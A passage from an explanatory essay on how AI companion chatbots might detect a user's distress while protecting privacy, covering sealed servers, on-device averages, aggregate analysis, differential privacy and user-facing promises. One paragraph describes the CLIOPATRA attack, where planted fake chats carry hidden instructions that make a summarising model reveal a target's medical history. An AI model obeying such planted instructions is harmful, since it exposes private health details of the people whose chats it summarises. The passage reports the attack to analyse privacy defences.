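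OpenAI's Private Safety Processing shows how a provider might receive warnings without receiving conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system, which uses automated software to look for misuse across business customers' related interactions. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The company previewed the system in August and planned to begin introducing it in September. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

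A companion could use a similar arrangement for distress, but the customer would hold the keys. If a council or care company bought the service, Ruth's words would be hidden from the AI company but not from the people who decide how much care she gets, so she would need her own key.

Human review is also harder, because a reviewer who sees only "suicide, severe" can't tell that Ruth was going to bed. In OpenAI's system, a customer who disputes an alert can choose to share the relevant content. Ruth's companion could likewise ask her to let a trained person read this one conversation, though someone in danger may refuse. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties of such systems.

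### A record that Ruth holds

Proton, the company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, promises on its *Lumo* page that only the user's device can decrypt conversations saved with its chatbot. This protects the saved conversations if someone breaks into the company's servers. It does not by itself protect a message while a model is answering it, so a provider might combine this encryption with a sealed server. A user who loses the key may also lose everything the companion remembers about them.

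The same page says that chats can't be "used to profile you". A company whose companion scores users' distress could not safely make that promise, because European law defines profiling broadly.

A user-held record lets a companion detect slow decline, which a detector with no memory can't do. Ruth might talk a little less each week for months without any single evening seeming unusual. To detect this, the companion needs a baseline, but that can be as small as one number.

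Let *x*(*t*) be the number of minutes Ruth talks in week *t*, and *m*(*t*) her running average after that week:

*m*(*t*) = (1 − *a*)*m*(*t* − 1) + *a* *x*(*t*)

The value of *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average adapts. If *a* is 0.2, the new average is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest week's total. The tablet can then delete the weekly total and the old average.

Suppose Ruth's weekly average starts at 210 minutes, or half an hour a night, and the companion asks how she is whenever her total for a week falls more than 20% below the stored average. The weekly figures are invented.

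| Week | Stored average before the week | Minutes Ruth talked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 205 | −2% |
| 2 | 209 | 215 | +3% |
| 3 | 210 | 190 | −10% |
| 4 | 206 | 195 | −5% |
| 5 | 204 | 170 | −17% |
| 6 | 197 | 165 | −16% |
| 7 | 191 | 150 | −21% |
| 8 | 183 | 140 | −23% |

The companion would ask in week 7. It would not ask if it compared each week only with the one before, because no weekly drop was larger than 13%.

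The average can also miss a decline, because it falls as Ruth talks less. If she talks *d* minutes less each week, the gap between her stored average and her latest total settles at *d*/*a*. When *a* is 0.2, a loss of two minutes a week produces a gap of only ten minutes. After a year she would be talking about half as much as before, but her latest week would be only about 9% below the average. With *a* at 0.02, the companion would ask after about six months, but the average would retain some information about much older weeks and take longer to adjust if she talks less for a happy reason, such as a new friend next door.

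Even one number is information about Ruth's health. Anyone who saw an average of 210 minutes in January and 174 in March would know that something had changed. Old copies reveal more, because rearranging the formula gives each week's total:

*x*(*t*) = (*m*(*t*) − (1 − *a*)*m*(*t* − 1))/*a*

A backup of every past average therefore reveals every weekly total. Storing the number on the tablet also achieves nothing if the provider's servers log the length of each conversation.

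PAIR's users wrote less for several reasons, and here too the number doesn't show what caused the change. A drop is reason enough to ask Ruth how she is, but not to notify her daughter.

### Patterns across many users

Some questions about distress don't require a file on anyone. A provider may want to know how often people mention loneliness, or whether its companion responds well when they do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a tool for such questions, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced. It works in four main stages:

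1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as the user's request, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. Another model writes a summary of each remaining group.
4. A final model checks the summaries for personal information.

In 2025, Anthropic studied emotional conversations using Clio, its tool for analysing chats in aggregate, and found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons. A companion provider could use such a result to learn whether its product is too compliant, but not to help a particular user in distress at the time.

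In 2026, the company let outsiders use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic says teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered a fixed set of the researchers' questions about each conversation.

Summaries of large groups of chats can still leak one person's private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wrote fake chats with the same details so that Clio would group them with the target's. The fake chats also contained hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The attacker added enough of them to reach the minimum group size that was supposed to protect the target. The attack extracted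 the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted information was almost always correct.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further protections. An outside audit during the 2026 pilot failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not consider attackers who plant conversations. The attack worked on fewer chats as the collection grew. The attack is unlikely to threaten Ruth, but her relatives know her age, her sex and most of her symptoms.

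Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Software adds random noise so that the published results would be almost as likely with or without a given person's data. *Urania* (2025) applies this to summaries of chatbot use, but *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that its guarantee covers one conversation. Ruth talks every night, so the guarantee does not cover all her conversations together.

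In the simplest form of differential privacy, one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For *k* conversations, the limit becomes *e*^(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one conversation but 20 for a month of daily conversations, and after a year the limit is too large to provide meaningful privacy. A companion provider would need a guarantee that covers everything a user says, which requires more noise or more users.

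### Are the errors worse for older users?

A provider that deletes everything can't show that its detector works as well for people Ruth's age as for other users. To measure sensitivity by age, it must know how old users are and which of them were in danger, including those the detector missed.

Finding those cases takes a lot of reading. If 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, as in the earlier illustration, a provider would have to check about 67,000 older users to find 100 real cases. Even if it did this, found 100 cases among younger users too, and measured a sensitivity of about 90% in both groups, the difference in sensitivity between the groups would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

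A panel of older volunteers is a better way to measure false alarms. They could give their ages, let researchers keep their scores, and talk to a clinician who can judge whether a flag was right. With 1,000 volunteers and a false alarm rate of 3%, researchers could estimate the rate to within about one percentage point after a week. But only one or two of the volunteers would be in crisis that week, too few to measure missed cases. Volunteers may also be healthier or more at ease with technology than people who don't volunteer.

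Synthetic conversations can supply as many dangerous cases as testers want without anyone reading real users' chats. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends using them for testing before release, together with outside collections of real conversations. However, synthetic conversations are limited by the writer's assumptions about how people in danger talk. When Stamatis and colleagues audited real conversations with Ash, they instructed their auditing model to allow for people who used indirect language, raised a subject tentatively to see the response, or denied a real risk. A script has to include each of these behaviours, and a 30-year-old writer or a language model may leave out cases such as an at-risk 81-year-old who talks only about her stomach.

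An outside auditor can make the results more credible, as Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp, but can't recover data that nobody collected. The auditor could run the volunteer panel and write synthetic tests with older people and clinicians, keeping the test cases secret so that developers can't tune the detector to them. It would then publish false alarms and missed cases by age group. This breakdown would be far better than an overall accuracy figure, though it wouldn't prove that the detector works equally well for everyone. The provider would need to keep ages and outcomes only for people who had agreed.

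### Later owners, courts and families

Technical limits last only as long as the provider keeps them. An update can give a detector a new purpose, or a supplier can change its terms. In 2026, Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later moved to soften the rule. A companion maker that had promised to keep no data would have had to stay with an older model, switch supplier or break its promise.

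Ruth's contract should therefore list the permitted purposes and require her consent to any new one. She should be able to refuse and still keep the companion. The provider's contracts with its suppliers should contain matching limits. The provider could also publish each version of the detector so that an auditor can see what changed.

Courts can demand whatever a company holds. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists legal proceedings as one way outsiders may get access to chats. A court may also stop a company from deleting data. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted for months. A provider can't promise Ruth that no court will ever see her conversations, but it can promise to resist broad demands and to tell her about them where the law allows.

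If someone buys the company, the contract can require the new owner to keep the same promises, or require the seller to delete personal data before the sale. Such terms may be hard to enforce in a bankruptcy, so it is safer if the company keeps little personal data in the first place. Non-profit ownership, such as a Swiss non-profit's ownership of Proton, can also make a sale to an advertising company less likely.

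Encryption protects users least from their own families. A daughter who set up the tablet probably knows the PIN and can ask her mother to show her the conversations. The account should belong to Ruth no matter who pays for it, and the provider's staff should refuse relatives' requests that Ruth has not approved. The provider can also leave out features that families might press her to switch on, such as a weekly mood report. None of this helps if she is afraid to say no to her daughter, so she also needs someone outside the family to talk to.

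### Which protections people trust

The protections engineers value most may do little to reassure users. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. The researchers had examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine controls, such as deletion, a memory switch and on-device processing. Each participant considered four of the nine, imagining a chatbot with one control at a time. They rated how the control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

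Participants gave the highest willingness ratings to deleting conversations and deleting the whole account, and the lowest to local processing. The odds of a higher rating were about a quarter as large for local processing as for deleting a conversation. Many participants did not understand what local processing meant. One thought it would let them continue the conversation on another device, and others expected a chatbot without the cloud to be less clever.

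Participants felt about as protected by an extra login step as by deletion, but the login step made them less willing to use the chatbot, partly because people in distress want help at once. They felt much less protected by a memory switch than by deletion, but expected the chatbot to be about as helpful with either.

About a third of participants said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest. A detector can't find distress that people don't express, so keeping less data might improve detection as well as privacy. But about a third of participants also doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 people said both.

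Participants feared people close to them as well as institutions. One worried about a "snoopy spouse", and another worried that a loved one would read the chats after the participant died. A third said that being too honest about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house."

Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing what a control does for the user, for example "Your conversations never leave your device" instead of "local-only processing". They did not test whether the new wording works. Participants made hypothetical choices, their average age was 43, and none of the nine controls concerned distress detection or alerts. Someone of Ruth's age might care less about deletion and more about who else can open the tablet. Still, if a provider moves its detector onto the device and describes the change in technical language, users may not recognize the benefit.

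### Which promises each design can keep

The table sets the six promises against a specific version of each design:

- **Score and delete:** the server deletes each conversation and score when the user finishes, but staff review serious flags before alerting a contact the user has chosen.
- **On-device:** the companion and detector both run on the tablet, which alerts the contact directly.
- **Sealed server:** the provider sees an alert's type and severity, and staff read a conversation only if the user releases it.
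- **User-held average:** the tablet stores one number, and the companion asks the user about any large drop.
- **Aggregate:** the provider studies emotional conversations in groups and publishes summaries.

| Promise | Score and delete | On-device | Sealed server | User-held average | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to infer emotion | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Not to store inferences | Kept, except flags under review | Kept | Kept, except alert type and severity | Kept, except the average on the tablet | Kept, except group summaries |
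| Not to build a baseline | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Not to let staff read conversations | Kept, except serious flags | Kept | Kept, except chats the user releases | Kept | Kept |
| Not to tell third parties | Kept, except the chosen contact | Kept, except the chosen contact | Kept, except the chosen contact | Kept | Kept, except published summaries |
| Not to use data for advertising or training | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

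Every design in the table breaks the promise not to infer emotion, because each one estimates something about how people are feeling. Whether a provider keeps the promise in the last row depends more on company policy than on engineering, since it could change the software in any of these designs to train on the conversations. If a provider combines designs, the worst of their results in each row applies to the combination.

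An accurate promise has to include the exceptions. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* comes close for the Trusted Contact feature. It tells users that unless ChatGPT warns them first, "the conversation will not be sent for human review". That is clear enough to test, but users could mistake it for a promise that OpenAI's staff never read chats for any other reason.

For a companion that combines "score and delete" with an average stored on the tablet, the provider could tell Ruth:

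> While you talk, our software checks what you say for signs that you may be in danger. It sometimes gets this wrong. If it finds a sign, your companion will ask what you meant. When you finish talking, we delete the conversation and the result from our computers, unless you have chosen a contact and the danger seems serious. In that case, we will tell you before a trained member of our staff reads that conversation. We may then ask your contact to ring you, but we will not send them your words. We delete our copy within a week. Your tablet keeps your saved conversations and one number, which is how long you usually talk. If you start talking much less, your companion will ask how you are. We cannot see the number, and you can erase it. Anyone who can unlock your tablet may be able to see what is on it. We do not use your conversations for advertising or to train AI. A court could order us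 to keep or hand over what we have. If we want to change any of this, we will ask you. You can say no and keep your companion.
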